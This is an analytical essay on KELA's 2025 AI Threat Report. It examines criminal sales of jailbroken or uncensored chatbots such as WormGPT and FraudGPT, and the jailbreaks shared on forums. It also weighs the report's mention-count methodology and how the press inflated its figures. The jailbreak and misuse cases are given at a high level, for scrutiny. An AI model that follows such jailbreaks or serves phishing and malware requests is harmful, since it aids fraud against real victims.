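# KELA's 2025 AI Threat Report on Criminal Use of AI Tools

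## What KELA published and what it says criminals do with AI

KELA's *2025 AI Threat Report*, released on 25 March 2025, is a 23-page document about how criminals use artificial intelligence. KELA, a threat-intelligence firm in Tel Aviv, monitors criminals and hostile states online and sells what it learns to organisations that need to defend themselves. The firm led its announcement with two figures: mentions of malicious AI tools in its data had risen 200% in 2024, and discussion of ways around the safety rules of public chatbots had risen 52%. Most of the report describes the tools on sale and gives examples of what criminals do with them. These examples vary a good deal in quality, but they are most of the report's evidence of how much crime lies behind the two percentages.

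Nir Barak, Yigal Naveh and Eran Shtauber founded KELA in 2009. According to Globes (2018), all three are veterans of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, and its research arms. The company took no institutional money until 2018, when the American private equity firm Vector Capital invested $50 million. Ravet (2018) gave the valuation as $200 million in *Vector Capital Buys 25% Stake in Dark Web Monitoring Company KELA*. KELA's product at the time was RaDark, software that searched criminal sites for threats to a particular client, such as employees' leaked passwords. KELA's customers included banks, retailers, energy companies and government agencies.

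The firm now belongs to a group of three companies, as KELA (2026) sets out. KELA itself sells threat intelligence, ULTRARED looks for weak points that a client exposes to the internet, and SLING assesses the risk that comes in through suppliers. Police forces use KELA's work too: on KELA's *Press Release* page the firm credits research that it shared with the FBI and Australian police in 2026 with leading to the arrest of alleged members of a group that went by the name TeamPCP. It also sells AiFort, a product that tests clients' own AI applications for weaknesses, so it has a commercial interest in the subject of the report. (Kela Technologies, an Israeli defence start-up, is a different company.)

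In the press release (KELA, 2025), Yael Kishon, KELA's AI Product & Research Lead, described a "seismic shift in the cyber threat landscape" and said criminals were "building entire sections in the underground ecosystem" for AI-powered crime.

### KELA's terms

The software at issue is the large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers requests in words or code. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies that offer these models to the public add guardrails, which are training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that the model answers ones it should refuse. KELA classifies jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection, a broader term for input that changes a model's behaviour in ways its makers did not intend.

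KELA uses the term "dark AI tool" for both jailbroken versions of public models such as ChatGPT and open-source models, which anyone can download and run, without guardrails. Criminals offer both kinds to one another, and the seller does not need to have built an AI model. KELA's definition also says that cybercriminals use these tools "to orchestrate their cyber attacks", but that use needs to be shown for each tool rather than assumed by definition.

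KELA gathers its data from the cybercrime underground, meaning the forums, marketplaces and chat channels where people discuss and sell stolen data, tools and criminal services. A mention is one appearance of a searched keyword in that data. An advertisement for a tool counts as a mention, and so does a question about whether the tool is a fraud. Neither shows that anyone bought the tool, used it or got it to work.

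The report gives two main examples of jailbreaks from the underground. On 21 August 2024, a user of BreachForums, an English-language forum, posted a role-play jailbreak for ChatGPT, in which the user asks the model to play a character whose rules conflict with its own. KELA writes that the method "allegedly" lets a user ask anything. Another person posted a mixture of techniques on Telegram, a messaging service, and claimed to have tested it on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. KELA does not report trying either jailbreak. It uses the posts to show that people share jailbreaks, and they are good evidence of that, but they are poor evidence of what happened after they were posted.

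The same chapter includes two cases outside its subject. The first is the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025, which KELA presents as the first recorded attack in the United States planned with ChatGPT's help. The event is real and well documented, but it was a physical attack, and KELA describes no jailbreak. The suspect asked about explosives and how to obtain them. In the second case, a judge fined three American lawyers in February 2025 for citing nonexistent court cases in a lawsuit against Walmart. Their firm's in-house AI tool had hallucinated the cases, meaning it had confidently made them up, and no cybercriminal was involved.

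### WormGPT and FraudGPT

KELA discusses WormGPT at greater length than any other tool. It says WormGPT has been offered in underground forums since July 2023 for EUR 100 to EUR 5,000, and runs on a customised version of GPT-J, an open-source model from 2021. The tool helps with phishing, or messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. It also helps with business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to make a payment. KELA calls WormGPT a "blackhat alternative" to commercial AI, where "blackhat" is hackers' slang for criminal.

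That phrase appeared earlier in a July 2023 post by Daniel Kelley for the email-security company SlashNext, which Security Boulevard republished as *WormGPT* (2023). Kelley wrote that the tool "presents itself as" a black-hat alternative. KELA writes that WormGPT "was developed as" one, which states the seller's claim as fact. Kelley had at least tried the product, asking it for an email that would press an account manager into paying a false invoice. He found the result "remarkably persuasive", but this was only his own judgement, because SlashNext didn't send the email to anyone.

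A month later Krebs on Security (2023) traced WormGPT to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, who said in an interview that roughly 200 customers had paid for it. Licences cost EUR 500 to EUR 5,000. KELA gives a lower starting price, and Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* gives a range of $70 to $5,600, so cheaper versions probably existed. Morais said anyone who tested WormGPT could see "no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks", apart from the size of its dataset. He had also begun to add guardrails. WormGPT by then blocked questions about ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and financial crime, and he was working on blocking business email compromise, the use that had made it famous. On the forums, the same seller was still promising malware that antivirus programs would miss.

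The interview came out on 8 August 2023. According to the security company SOCRadar, WormGPT's creator shut the tool down that day, and by the next day another seller was advertising a replacement, Evil-GPT, for ten dollars.

KELA leaves out the shutdown of the original WormGPT. This is a serious omission because KELA goes on to write that criminals were "constantly looking for WormGPT" and similar tools in 2024, months after the original had closed. By then WormGPT was mostly a name, and several people were willing to sell tools under it, as they still are. In late 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a product it calls WormGPT 4, which had been on sale since September at $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. Its sellers would not say whether they had trained their own model or were using a jailbreak to send requests to someone else's.

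FraudGPT, the second product KELA singles out, appeared in the same month as WormGPT. A seller called "canadiankingpin" promoted it as a chatbot for making phishing pages and for finding card numbers that thieves can use with less risk of being stopped, because Visa's extra identity check doesn't cover them. KELA prices it at $89 a month or $199 for life. In 2023, Netenrich, the security company whose researchers first reported on the tool, recorded higher prices of $200 a month and $1,700 a year. *FraudGPT, a new malicious generative AI tool appears in the threat landscape* (Paganini, 2023) added a six-month price of $1,000. *Decoding the Threat Landscape* (Falade, 2023), an academic paper assembled from 39 blog posts, gives the same monthly and yearly prices as Netenrich. All of these 2023 figures seem to come from Netenrich's one sighting, so their agreement does little to confirm them.

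KELA's report lists lifetime access to FraudGPT for $199, a dollar less than one month cost in July 2023. KELA does not date its prices or comment on the gap. The seller may have cut the price after failing to find buyers at $200 a month, or other people may have taken over the name, as they did with WormGPT. Knowing whether either happened would help readers judge how healthy this market is, and a falling price is hard to reconcile with the "high demand" KELA describes.

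The report gives only one example of a customer, rather than a seller, describing the use of a branded criminal chatbot. On 10 November 2024, a forum user named "Ghost06220" claimed to have used FraudGPT to write scripts for a USB Rubber Ducky, a device that looks like a memory stick but acts as a keyboard, typing commands into the computer it is plugged into. Security testers use the device legitimately. KELA does not report that anyone ran the scripts.

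KELA argues that tools like these lower the skill and cost that cybercrime requires, and that they have become subscription services any beginner can rent. This is plausible, but the report gives no example of a beginner doing so.

### Kill Security's warning

KELA acknowledges that many dark AI tools "turn out to be scams", and the example it gives is the strongest evidence in the report against the headline. Kill Security, a ransomware group, publicly accused several WormGPT sellers of being scammers, mocked one as unskilled and leaked that seller's prompt for free. It also warned other criminals against paying USD 200 for the tool.

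A prompt is text that a user types into a model. If the leaked prompt was the main part of the product, a buyer would have paid $200 for instructions to paste into somebody else's chatbot. As alternatives, Kill Security suggested using FlowGPT, a public website where people make customised chatbots (including one named WormGPT), training one's own uncensored model, or jailbreaking a public one.

Among the people KELA quotes, Kill Security is the only group with its own criminal business that gives an opinion on whether these tools are worth the money. It said they were not, though it is not a neutral source, and gangs insult one another for many reasons. KELA attributes the scams to high demand. That may be right, since scammers have little reason to fake a product that no one wants, but it also means that some of the people who wanted these tools paid and got nothing. Warnings that name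 WormGPT, like Kill Security's, also add to the number of times it is mentioned.

Later reports suggest the gang's advice was sound. KELA's *2026 AI Threat Landscape Report* (2026) highlights a move by criminals towards open-source models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, which they run on their own machines. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a market that by the end of 2025 had consolidated around jailbreaks sold as a service.

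### The five uses

KELA sorts criminal uses of AI into five kinds and illustrates each with posts from the underground, news stories and other organisations' research. An advertisement shows only that someone was trying to sell something. A forum user who posts a model's output has at least shown that the model produced it. Evidence of harm to a victim requires an incident that someone outside the forum has documented, and KELA has few of those.

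The first use is phishing and other social engineering, the general term for tricking people rather than breaking into machines. On 7 January 2025, a member of Exploit, a Russian-language forum, posted a guide to cloning a chief executive's voice and using it to order an urgent payment by telephone. KELA does not link the guide to any fraud. On 16 March 2025, nine days before the report came out, another person offered voice phishing software from USD 2,000. The seller claimed it would automatically call long lists of numbers and connect anyone who answered to an AI bot.

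The number in this chapter comes from research in Harvard Business Review, which found that automating phishing with AI cuts its cost by more than 95% with equal or better success. KELA cites this finding to show what the technology makes possible, writing that criminals "can massively boost" their campaigns. KELA also states in its key findings that AI phishing has "increased in effectiveness", but the report contains no year-to-year measurement to support this.

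The second use, vulnerability research, means looking for flaws in software that an attacker could exploit. KELA's evidence for it is thin. On 16 February 2025 a forum user recommended the Chinese model DeepSeek for finding ways to exploit a known flaw in Cacti, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. KELA does not mention anyone who took the advice. Yet in a blog post summarising the report, *AI Jailbreaking Interest Surged 50% in 2024*, Kishon (2025) wrote that threat actors "utilized" DeepSeek "to exploit software vulnerabilities". KELA had better evidence from its own tests in January 2025, which found DeepSeek open to several kinds of prompt injection, but those tests show a weakness in the model and don't show that criminals used it.

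KELA reports more about the third use, malware. In an exchange similar to the DeepSeek recommendation, a forum user wanted an uncensored AI tool for writing malware, and another replied that DeepSeek would do. Another example is EvilAI, a Telegram chatbot priced from USD 10 to USD 60 depending on its features. Its promoter claimed to have used it to write an infostealer, a program that copies all the saved passwords from an infected computer. He also said that the bot combined GPT-4 with models from the French company Mistral and had been trained on malware and phishing pages. All of these details come from the man selling the bot. He also promised free access to anyone who would advertise it on a Telegram channel, so mentions of EvilAI could increase even if nobody bought it.

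The third malware example is the best of the group because it is a demonstration. A forum user ran a variant of Mixtral, an open-source model from Mistral, and posted the ransomware code it produced. A reader can therefore be fairly sure that the AI did what the poster said it did. KELA reports no test of the code and no victim, so it is unclear whether the code worked. The poster used a free model and did not need WormGPT.

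The fourth use is identity fraud. KELA first cites a December 2024 FBI warning that criminals were using generative AI to make fraud more convincing and more widespread. KELA itself observed a trade in deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio of a person. Banks and financial platforms have to check who their customers are, a process known as KYC ("know your customer"), and some do it with a photograph or video of the applicant's face. A fraudster with a convincing fake face could open an account or take out a loan as someone else. KELA writes of "high demand and supply" in 2024 for tools meant to pass these checks, and shows one post from a person looking for such a tool and one from a person claiming to offer one. These posts establish that the trade exists but give little indication of its size. KELA gives no case of such a tool fooling a bank.

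This chapter also contains the only documented attack on a named company among the five uses. In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The impostor wanted a signature on a confidentiality agreement for a supposed acquisition, and then used deepfake audio to imitate Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The fraud failed when the executive asked a question that only Vigna could have answered. KELA takes the story from MIT Sloan Management Review. It would fit better in the first chapter, next to the guide to cloning a chief executive's voice, because it shows that people attempt this kind of fraud. KELA does not connect the Ferrari attempt to any underground tool.

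KELA's evidence is weakest for the fifth use, automated attacks. KELA says a model could learn from leaked passwords to guess new ones, or could help criminals try stolen passwords on many sites at once, but gives no case of either. Its first actual example is "DDoS Tornado", JavaScript code that someone posted on 11 January 2025. A DDoS (distributed denial of service) attack floods a website with so many requests that it stops responding. KELA says the code sends excessive requests and may get past protective services such as Cloudflare, but its description doesn't mention AI. People have written such tools for decades, and without more detail it is hard to see why the report includes this one.

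The hacktivist group Moroccan Soldiers announced that its botnet, a network of hijacked computers, used "AI-driven evasion techniques" to get past security systems. Hacktivists attack for political ends and depend on publicity, so their boasts deserve little trust. The last example, DarkGPT, is more plausible. KELA describes it as a jailbroken version of GPT-4 that searches stealer logs, the files of passwords and other data that infostealers collect, and picks out valuable accounts such as corporate ones. LLMs are good at sorting through large amounts of text, and a criminal with millions of stolen passwords has an obvious need for that. But KELA again has only the post in which someone shared the tool, and writes that it "allegedly" speeds up the search.

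### Cases from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

KELA ends its survey with cases reported by other companies. Google had reported that state-backed hacking groups from Iran, China, Russia and North Korea used its Gemini model to research targets and software flaws and to get help with malicious scripts. The Iranian groups used it most, including to research defence organisations and write phishing material. OpenAI had found ChatGPT being used in Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign that spread anti-Ukrainian comments, memes and translated articles in five languages. On 21 February 2025, OpenAI also removed accounts from China and North Korea that it believed were used for surveillance and to influence opinion. On 27 February, Microsoft identified Storm-2139, a network that had abused AI services, including Microsoft's own, to produce offensive and harmful content.

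This is the report's strongest evidence of AI use, because Google, OpenAI and Microsoft run the services and can see what an account does with them, while KELA reads forums and sees what people choose to post. A later Google report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes attackers who became more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in the last months of 2025.

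The cases support a somewhat different thesis from KELA's. Doppelganger is a propaganda campaign, and the groups in Google's report work for governments. More importantly, everyone in these cases used the ordinary commercial services of large American companies. In KELA's account, none of them had bought WormGPT, FraudGPT or anything similar, and the 200% figure is based on those names.

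## How KELA counted mentions and what the counts can show

KELA does not describe its method, but its chart captions and product documents show roughly how it works. Its software collects posts from the cybercrime underground and stores them in a "data lake", a large searchable archive. KELA searched the archive for keywords such as the names of tools, added up the results for 2023 and for 2024, and compared the two totals. It prints the totals for both searches, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

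| Search | 2023 | 2024 | Increase | Mentions a day in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark AI tools | 1,632 | 5,214 | 219.5% | 14.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 2,747 | 4,167 | 51.7% | 11.4 |

KELA found 3.2 times as many mentions of dark AI tools in 2024 as in 2023. The total rose by 3,582 from 1,632, an increase of 219.5%. Mentions of jailbreaks rose by 1,420 from 2,747, an increase of 51.7%.

KELA gives several versions of these percentages, all consistent with the same totals. The report's summary gives 200% and 52%, while the text beside the totals gives 219% and 51%. Kishon gives 200% and 50% in the blog post about the report. The 52% is 51.7% rounded, the 51% is the same figure with its decimal dropped, and the 200% and 50% look like round numbers chosen for a headline. KELA doesn't explain the differences, but they matter little, and the best-known figure, 200%, understates the firm's own result.

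The daily averages are more useful than the percentages for judging scale. Mentions of dark AI tools averaged 434.5 a month, or about fourteen a day, which is not many for everything KELA monitors. KELA's *Three Months After the Storm* (2024), a study of whether criminals were leaving Telegram, found an average of about 247,000 links a month from one set of criminal Telegram channels to other Telegram groups and channels. Links and mentions are different, so the comparison is rough, but these tools were clearly a small part of what criminals were posting.

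### What KELA searched for

KELA's caption gives the jailbreak search as "jailbreak & ChatGPT OR Claude OR Gemini". Without brackets, this could match only posts that contain "jailbreak" and at least one of the three names, as KELA's text implies. Or it could match posts that contain both "jailbreak" and "ChatGPT", plus any post that mentions Claude or Gemini. Under the second reading, an advertisement for a stolen Gemini account would count as a mention of jailbreaking.

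Search programs interpret such a query differently. Elastic's data-exploration program, Kibana, interprets a query of this form broadly, while some of the company's other software interprets it narrowly, according to *Kibana Query Language (KQL) syntax reference*, Elastic's manual for a widely used search language. Elastic advises users to add brackets. There is no sign that KELA uses this software, and its analysts may have typed the brackets but left them out of the caption. The narrow reading seems more likely, because the broad one should have produced far more than 11 results a day.

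Even the narrow search would count some irrelevant posts and miss some relevant ones. KELA notes that "jailbreak" first meant removing restrictions from phones, so a post offering both phone jailbreaks and ChatGPT accounts would count. The search would miss a post that shared a working jailbreak without using the word, or one that mentioned only DeepSeek. "Gemini" is also a poor keyword for comparing these two years. Google's chatbot was called Bard until February 2024, so a post from mid-2023 about jailbreaking it would not match unless KELA also searched for the old name. Missing those posts would have made the increase look larger, though probably only slightly, since ChatGPT was by far the best-known chatbot in both years.

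KELA does not publish a search query for the dark AI tools. Kishon names WormGPT, WolfGPT, DarkGPT and FraudGPT "and others", but KELA has not published the full list. If its analysts drew up the list in early 2025, they would naturally have included tools that people were discussing in 2024. Some of those tools may not have existed in 2023 and could add only to the 2024 total. The list might also omit tools that people discussed in 2023 and then forgot. Both effects would make the percentage increase too high.

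### The 94% figure

A month before the AI report, KELA published another count of much the same thing in its annual review, *The State of Cybercrime 2024* (2025), which its website offers as *The State of Cybercrime 2025 Report*. The review is the source of a third percentage, 94%, which some news stories mixed with the other two. For example, GBHackers' *Malicious AI Tools See 200% Surge as ChatGPT Jailbreaking Talks Increase* (2025) put the 200% and 52% in its headline and opened with the 94%.

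KELA says it searched for the names of five models (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Llama) combined with variations of "jailbreak" or "exploit". A chart in the review shows 682 mentions in 2023 and 1,323 in 2024, which is an increase of 94.0%, though the review does not print the percentage.

This search is wider than the AI report's search on the narrow reading, because it includes more model names and an extra keyword. Any post that contains both "jailbreak" and "ChatGPT" should match both searches. A wider search of the same archive cannot return fewer results, but this one returned about a quarter as many for 2023 and about a third as many for 2024.

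KELA must therefore have done something differently the second time. It may have searched more sources, stopped removing duplicates, or counted every appearance of a word instead of counting posts. It may also have used the broad reading of the query after all. The change lowered the increase for the same two years from 94% to 52%. Such a large difference between counts that one company published within weeks of each other suggests that neither percentage is at all precise.

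Neither count is adjusted for the growth in ordinary chatbot use. KELA also reports finding stolen logins for 154,000 ChatGPT accounts in 2023 and 3 million in 2024, although the number of infected computers had hardly changed. Some of the increase may come from changes in how KELA collected or counted the logins, but it also suggests that many more of the victims had ChatGPT accounts. Criminals were presumably taking up chatbots too, so talk of jailbreaks would have grown even if the share of criminal users trying to get around guardrails had stayed the same.

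### Changes in the collection

KELA writes that the mentions appeared in "cybercrime forums", but it labels the totals as coming from its "platform" and its "data lake", which contain much more than forum posts. KELA (2020) announced that it was adding closed Telegram groups and Discord channels. KELA now also lists infostealer logs, leaked passwords and ransomware gangs' websites among its sources. In the AI report, KELA doesn't say which of these sources it searched for the two counts.

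The 2025 AI Threat Report also doesn't say whether the sources were the same in both years. They probably weren't, because KELA's *Investigate* (2023), a datasheet for the firm's search product, advertises "ongoing source addition". Adding sources helps customers, who want KELA to watch new criminal channels as soon as they open, but it makes comparisons between years much harder.

Suppose, for example, that a firm monitors 100 channels, each with 10,000 posts a year, and one post in every thousand mentions a dark AI tool. The firm finds 1,000 mentions in the first year. In the second year it adds another 100 channels of the same kind, and the rate of mentions stays the same. The firm now finds 2,000 mentions and can report a 100% increase that comes entirely from monitoring more channels.

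To produce KELA's result this way, the collection would have had to more than triple in a year, which seems unlikely. But the new channels may differ from the old ones. Suppose the firm adds only 10 channels, all run by people who sell AI tools, and one post in 50 there mentions such a tool. Those channels add 2,000 mentions, raising the total from 1,000 to 3,000. The firm could then report a 200% increase in mentions after expanding its collection by 10%.

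KELA could rule this out by publishing the total number of posts it searched each year, so that readers could calculate mentions per thousand posts. It could also repeat the count using only the sources it monitored throughout both years.

The way KELA dates posts may also distort its yearly totals. VirusTotal's *Dark web guide*, the manual for a comparable Google product, says that the software gives an item its publication date where possible and otherwise the date of collection. If KELA's software does the same, the 2024 total could include some posts from 2023 that KELA found late. The 2024 total could also be too low. In its annual review, KELA warns that its figures for infected computers at the end of 2024 are probably too low because more data would arrive in the following months. KELA gives no such warning about the mentions, but if the same is true of forum posts, it has understated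 the increase.

### Repeated posts and different kinds of mention

Criminals who advertise on Telegram often post the same message many times. KELA does not say whether it counted each copy, although it had recently shown in its Telegram study how much copies can distort a total. In that study, KELA saw criminals sharing more links to Signal, a rival messaging service, but found that most of the links came from five groups repeatedly promoting the same Signal channels. It concluded that Signal's popularity had not grown significantly.

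This was good work, and KELA could have done the same with mentions of WormGPT. The study gives a reason to expect more copies in 2024. Telegram was closing criminal channels faster, and their owners kept backup channels. If a seller posted the same advertisement in the main and backup channels, it would be counted as two mentions in a simple count.

KELA also doesn't break the totals down into advertisements, requests, news and warnings about scams. The report shows that advertisements, requests and warnings were all present, and KELA's annual review says that its counts of software flaws on criminal forums include "news chatter". What the increase means depends on the mix. If most of the extra mentions in 2024 were requests from people who wanted WormGPT, demand was growing. If they were mostly advertisements, more people were trying to sell it, perhaps to very few buyers. A rise in warnings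 like Kill Security's would suggest that criminals were losing interest, or at least losing money to scams.

Someone would have to read the posts to find out. A researcher could sort a random sample of 500 of the 5,214 posts in a few days and estimate each group's share to within about five percentage points. Academic researchers already do similar work. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, published their search words and cut-off dates, counted each discussion thread once however many times a word appeared in it, and read more than 3,000 threads by hand.

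### Six months against twelve

KELA may be comparing about six months of discussion in 2023 with twelve in 2024, because WormGPT and FraudGPT both went on sale in the middle of 2023 and there was little to mention before then. This problem would remain even if KELA had collected every mention.

If all 1,632 mentions in 2023 fell within the last six months of that year, they averaged 272 a month. The 2024 average was 434.5 a month, so the monthly rate would have risen by about 60%, compared with 219% for the yearly totals.

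This illustration depends on the six-month assumption. The starting point is roughly right, since SOCRadar dates the WormGPT seller's launch post to 28 June. But Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* found that the seller had announced WormGPT as a work in progress on Hack Forums in March. If the mentions were spread evenly from March to December, the 2023 average would fall to 163 a month and the increase would be 166%. An even spread is unlikely because people had much more to say about WormGPT once they could buy it, so the true increase is probably closer to 60%. KELA's unpublished keywords could change this estimate if any refer to tools that were already popular at the start of 2023.

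This problem affects the jailbreak count less, because ChatGPT was available throughout both years. That count rose by 52%, so under the six-month assumption, mentions of dark AI tools and of jailbreaks grew at similar rates, and the gap between KELA's two headline figures comes mainly from WormGPT's launch date.

Monthly totals would answer the question, and KELA must have them, since it needs dates to sort the mentions by year. They would also show whether interest was still growing at the end of 2024 or had peaked earlier. A total for 2025 would allow a comparison between two full years, but the highlights of KELA's 2026 report don't include one.

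### What the count is good for

KELA built its search system to warn customers, and most of these problems are unimportant for that purpose. A bank that wants to know whether criminals are discussing a new tool needs to see only the first few posts, and duplicates waste little of its time. KELA's own marketing gives a 2026 example of how a single post can be valuable. Within six days of a software flaw being published, someone had posted working attack code for it on a criminal forum, while a widely used forecasting model put the chance of exploitation at 2.3% and the flaw was not yet on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

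KELA can also search closed chat groups that most outsiders never see, in more than 100 languages, and find text inside images. A researcher who read only the large English-language forums would miss much of this material.

KELA also deserves credit for printing its totals. Hughes and colleagues observe that security vendors and AI companies generally do not release the data behind their reports. KELA has not done so either, but its four totals let a reader check the percentages and see how small the numbers are. The totals make it fairly likely that criminals talked about these tools more in 2024 than in 2023, since even the six-month illustration leaves an increase of 60%. KELA's annual review adds some support from outside the count. Forums such as HackForums and XSS had opened sections for jailbreaks and dark AI tools, which they would have had little reason to do if few members were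 interested.

The number of mentions is a much poorer guide to how dangerous something is, or to what a company should deal with first. According to the same review, the software flaw that criminals mentioned most in 2024 was in FortiOS, the operating system of Fortinet's widely used firewalls. It lets an attacker run unauthorised code on the device. KELA counted 67 mentions of the flaw on cybercrime forums. KELA's total for dark AI tools such as WormGPT is almost 78 times as high, although that search may have covered more sources, and people do not always refer to a flaw by its catalogue number.

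## How the press and the security industry used the figures

KELA printed its totals in the report but left them out of the press release, and most news coverage relied on the release. Trade press readers therefore learned of a 200% rise, but not that it brought the total to only about fourteen mentions a day. The outlets also disagreed about what had risen.

### The press release

The report and the first sentence of the release both state the finding fairly carefully, as an increase in mentions of malicious AI tools. But the release's headline, "KELA Cyber Finds 200% Surge in Cybercriminals Seeking AI to Launch Attacks" (KELA, 2025), makes a different claim. KELA counted mentions rather than criminals, and some of those mentions came from people selling tools or warning others not to buy them. A keyword search also cannot show whether anyone intends to launch an attack.

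The word "seeking" in the headline probably comes from the sentence just before the 200% figure in the report, where KELA writes that criminals were "constantly looking for" WormGPT and similar tools. That sentence is an analyst's impression from reading forums, while the next one gives a count. The headline writer seems to have combined the two, making the impression look like a measured result.

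KELA's release also makes smaller changes to the report's claims. It changes "malicious AI tools" to "malicious AI tools and tactics", although the firm's own caption describes a search for tools such as WormGPT. It adds "at scale" to the claim that criminals use AI to write malware, although the report's best evidence for this is one forum user who posted one piece of ransomware code. It also lists Claude among the models that criminals "increasingly leveraged", but Claude appears in the report only as a search keyword.

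The release's most misleading change is to leave out the report's statement that many dark AI tools are scams, along with Kill Security's warning. A journalist who read only the release had no reason to doubt that the products on sale were real.

### How the story spread

Several of the news stories copied or summarized the press release or another news story. CIO Influence's *KELA Cyber Finds 200% Surge in Cybercriminals Seeking AI to Launch Attacks* is the release with a few misplaced commas. SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025) is time-stamped 8 a.m. in New York, the same moment as the release (2 p.m. in Tel Aviv), so its reporter probably had an advance copy. SC Media's *Malicious AI tools, AI jailbreaks increasingly sought by cybercriminals* is a one-paragraph summary of SiliconANGLE's story. *KELA* (Gülen, 2025), an article on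 the technology site Dataconomy, follows SiliconANGLE's story so closely in order and detail that it is probably also a summary of it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%* is the only article that clearly draws on the full report. It quotes passages not in the press release.

| Outlet | Date in 2025 | Claim | Does KELA's report support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
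| KELA (press release) | 25 March | 200% surge in criminals seeking AI to launch attacks | No. KELA counted mentions, not people or their aims |
| SiliconANGLE | 25 March | Mentions of malicious AI tools up 200% | Yes |
| Infosecurity Magazine | 25 March or later | Mentions up 200% in the headline, 219% in the text | Yes. Both figures are KELA's |
| SC Media | 25 March or later | Intrusions increasingly involve tools such as WormGPT | No. KELA did not count intrusions |
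| Dataconomy | 26 March | AI chatter exceeds cybercrime chatter by 200% | No. KELA gives no total for cybercrime chatter |
| GBHackers | By 22 April | Malicious AI tools up 200% | No. KELA did not count tools |
| CIO Influence | 25 March or later | Same headline as the release | No, for the same reason |

Infosecurity Magazine evidently drew on both KELA's report and its release, so its two percentages are not a mistake. The 219% appears only in the report, and the phrase "tools and tactics", which follows it in the article, appears only in the release. The magazine was also the only one of the six outlets to mention the scams, but it presented them as a sign of success, writing that the tools were so widespread and in demand that "several threat actors" were selling fakes. KELA said that many of the tools turn out to be scams, which should make readers less sure how widespread the real ones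 are.

SC Media's error is the most serious, and it came from a few small rewordings. KELA had written that criminals were "distributing and selling" dark AI tools. SiliconANGLE wrote that they were "increasingly distributing and monetizing" tools designed to automate phishing and malware development. SC Media then reported, as a KELA finding, that intrusions, or break-ins to computer networks, had "increasingly involved" such tools. KELA's report describes no break-in in which the attacker used WormGPT or FraudGPT, let alone a rising number of them. A company's security manager who read the SC Media summary could reasonably have concluded that investigators were finding these products in real attacks.

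Gülen's article begins with an accurate account of the 200% figure, but its headline is "Malicious AI chatter outbumps cybercrime chatter by 200%". Read literally, the headline means that criminals talk about malicious AI three times as much as they talk about cybercrime. That is impossible, because talk of WormGPT on a criminal forum is itself a very small part of cybercrime chatter. Perhaps Gülen meant that talk about AI had grown faster, but KELA published no growth rate for cybercrime chatter as a whole. Gülen ends with several paragraphs of commentary, writing that criminals are "perfecting their AI hacking methods" and that new jailbreaks outnumber the measures against them. KELA did not measure the quality of criminals' methods or the number of countermeasures.

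GBHackers wrote in its headline that the tools themselves had surged, and its article, a summary of KELA's annual review, never explains the 200%. But mentions of tools can triple without anyone making a new one. *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet*, from the security company Sophos, reports only three new products of this kind in a year on the forums its researchers followed.

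None of the six outlets quoted anyone outside KELA, asked how KELA had counted, or printed the totals. Five used the same quotation from Kishon, including her statement that organisations "must adopt AI-driven defenses". Kishon's employer, KELA, sells such defences, but only Infosecurity Magazine indicated this, by calling it "the vendor". A reporter with the full report could at least have printed the figure of 5,214 next to the percentage.

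The press still reports counts of criminal chatter. In June 2026, Muncaster (2026) covered the dark-web market for AI crime tools in *Infosecurity Europe*, under a headline that again described the tools as surging. Four months later, Help Net Security handled a similar figure better. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a finding by the security company Bitsight that chatter about AI agents had jumped 67%, but its headline was about something more specific, an autonomous hacking tool on sale in criminal forums. The tool runs on stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid AI service.

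### What KELA was selling

KELA's report ends with a chapter called "Fight AI with AI", which recommends that organisations test AI applications for weaknesses, train their employees, adopt AI-based security software, and monitor how criminals use AI. It invites readers to try KELA's AiFort for the testing, and recommends AiFort and KELA's monitoring platform for the monitoring. The next two pages advertise a free trial, a demonstration, and a customer rating higher than that of Recorded Future, a competitor.

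The sales message also appears at the front of the report. The last of the six "notable findings" in KELA's summary is that organisations must adopt AI-driven defences. This is advice, and nothing KELA found supports it directly, because the report contains no test of any defence. The attempt on Ferrari failed because an executive thought quickly. That is a good argument for training employees, the only one of the four recommendations that doesn't call for more technology.

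AiFort is an odd response to the 200% figure, because a bank could use it to make its customer-service chatbot perfectly secure and still receive just as many phishing emails from people using WormGPT. The 52% rise in talk of jailbreaks is more relevant to AiFort, since a jailbreak that works on ChatGPT may also work on a company's chatbot built on the same model, and KELA warns that jailbreaks can expose data that users should not see. The monitoring platform fits the evidence better than AiFort, because customers could use it to find out whether criminals were discussing them.

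KELA kept using the number after the launch. On the report's download page, it lists the "200% surge in mentions" first among the things readers will learn. That wording is accurate, unlike the press release's headline. KELA also asks readers there whether their organisation is ready to defend itself. In the firm's webinar, *Dark AI Uncovered*, Kishon and Lin Levi, a threat-intelligence analyst, promised to show real underground chats about tools such as WormGPT. Viewers have to fill in a form first, a common way for companies to collect the names of possible customers. A banner on the same page now advertises the 2026 report with the line "Offensive AI Has Gone Autonomous".

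None of this makes the count false. KELA can afford to keep its archive because customers pay for the results, and few newspapers or universities could build one like it. A reader who ignored every company with something to sell would also lose some of the best evidence against KELA's account. *Emerging AI Threats*, published by Recorded Future, the competitor in KELA's advertising, reports that references to guides and tools for misusing LLMs have "decreased significantly" on criminal forums. Recorded Future also sells monitoring, so a rise would presumably have been just as useful to it as to KELA.

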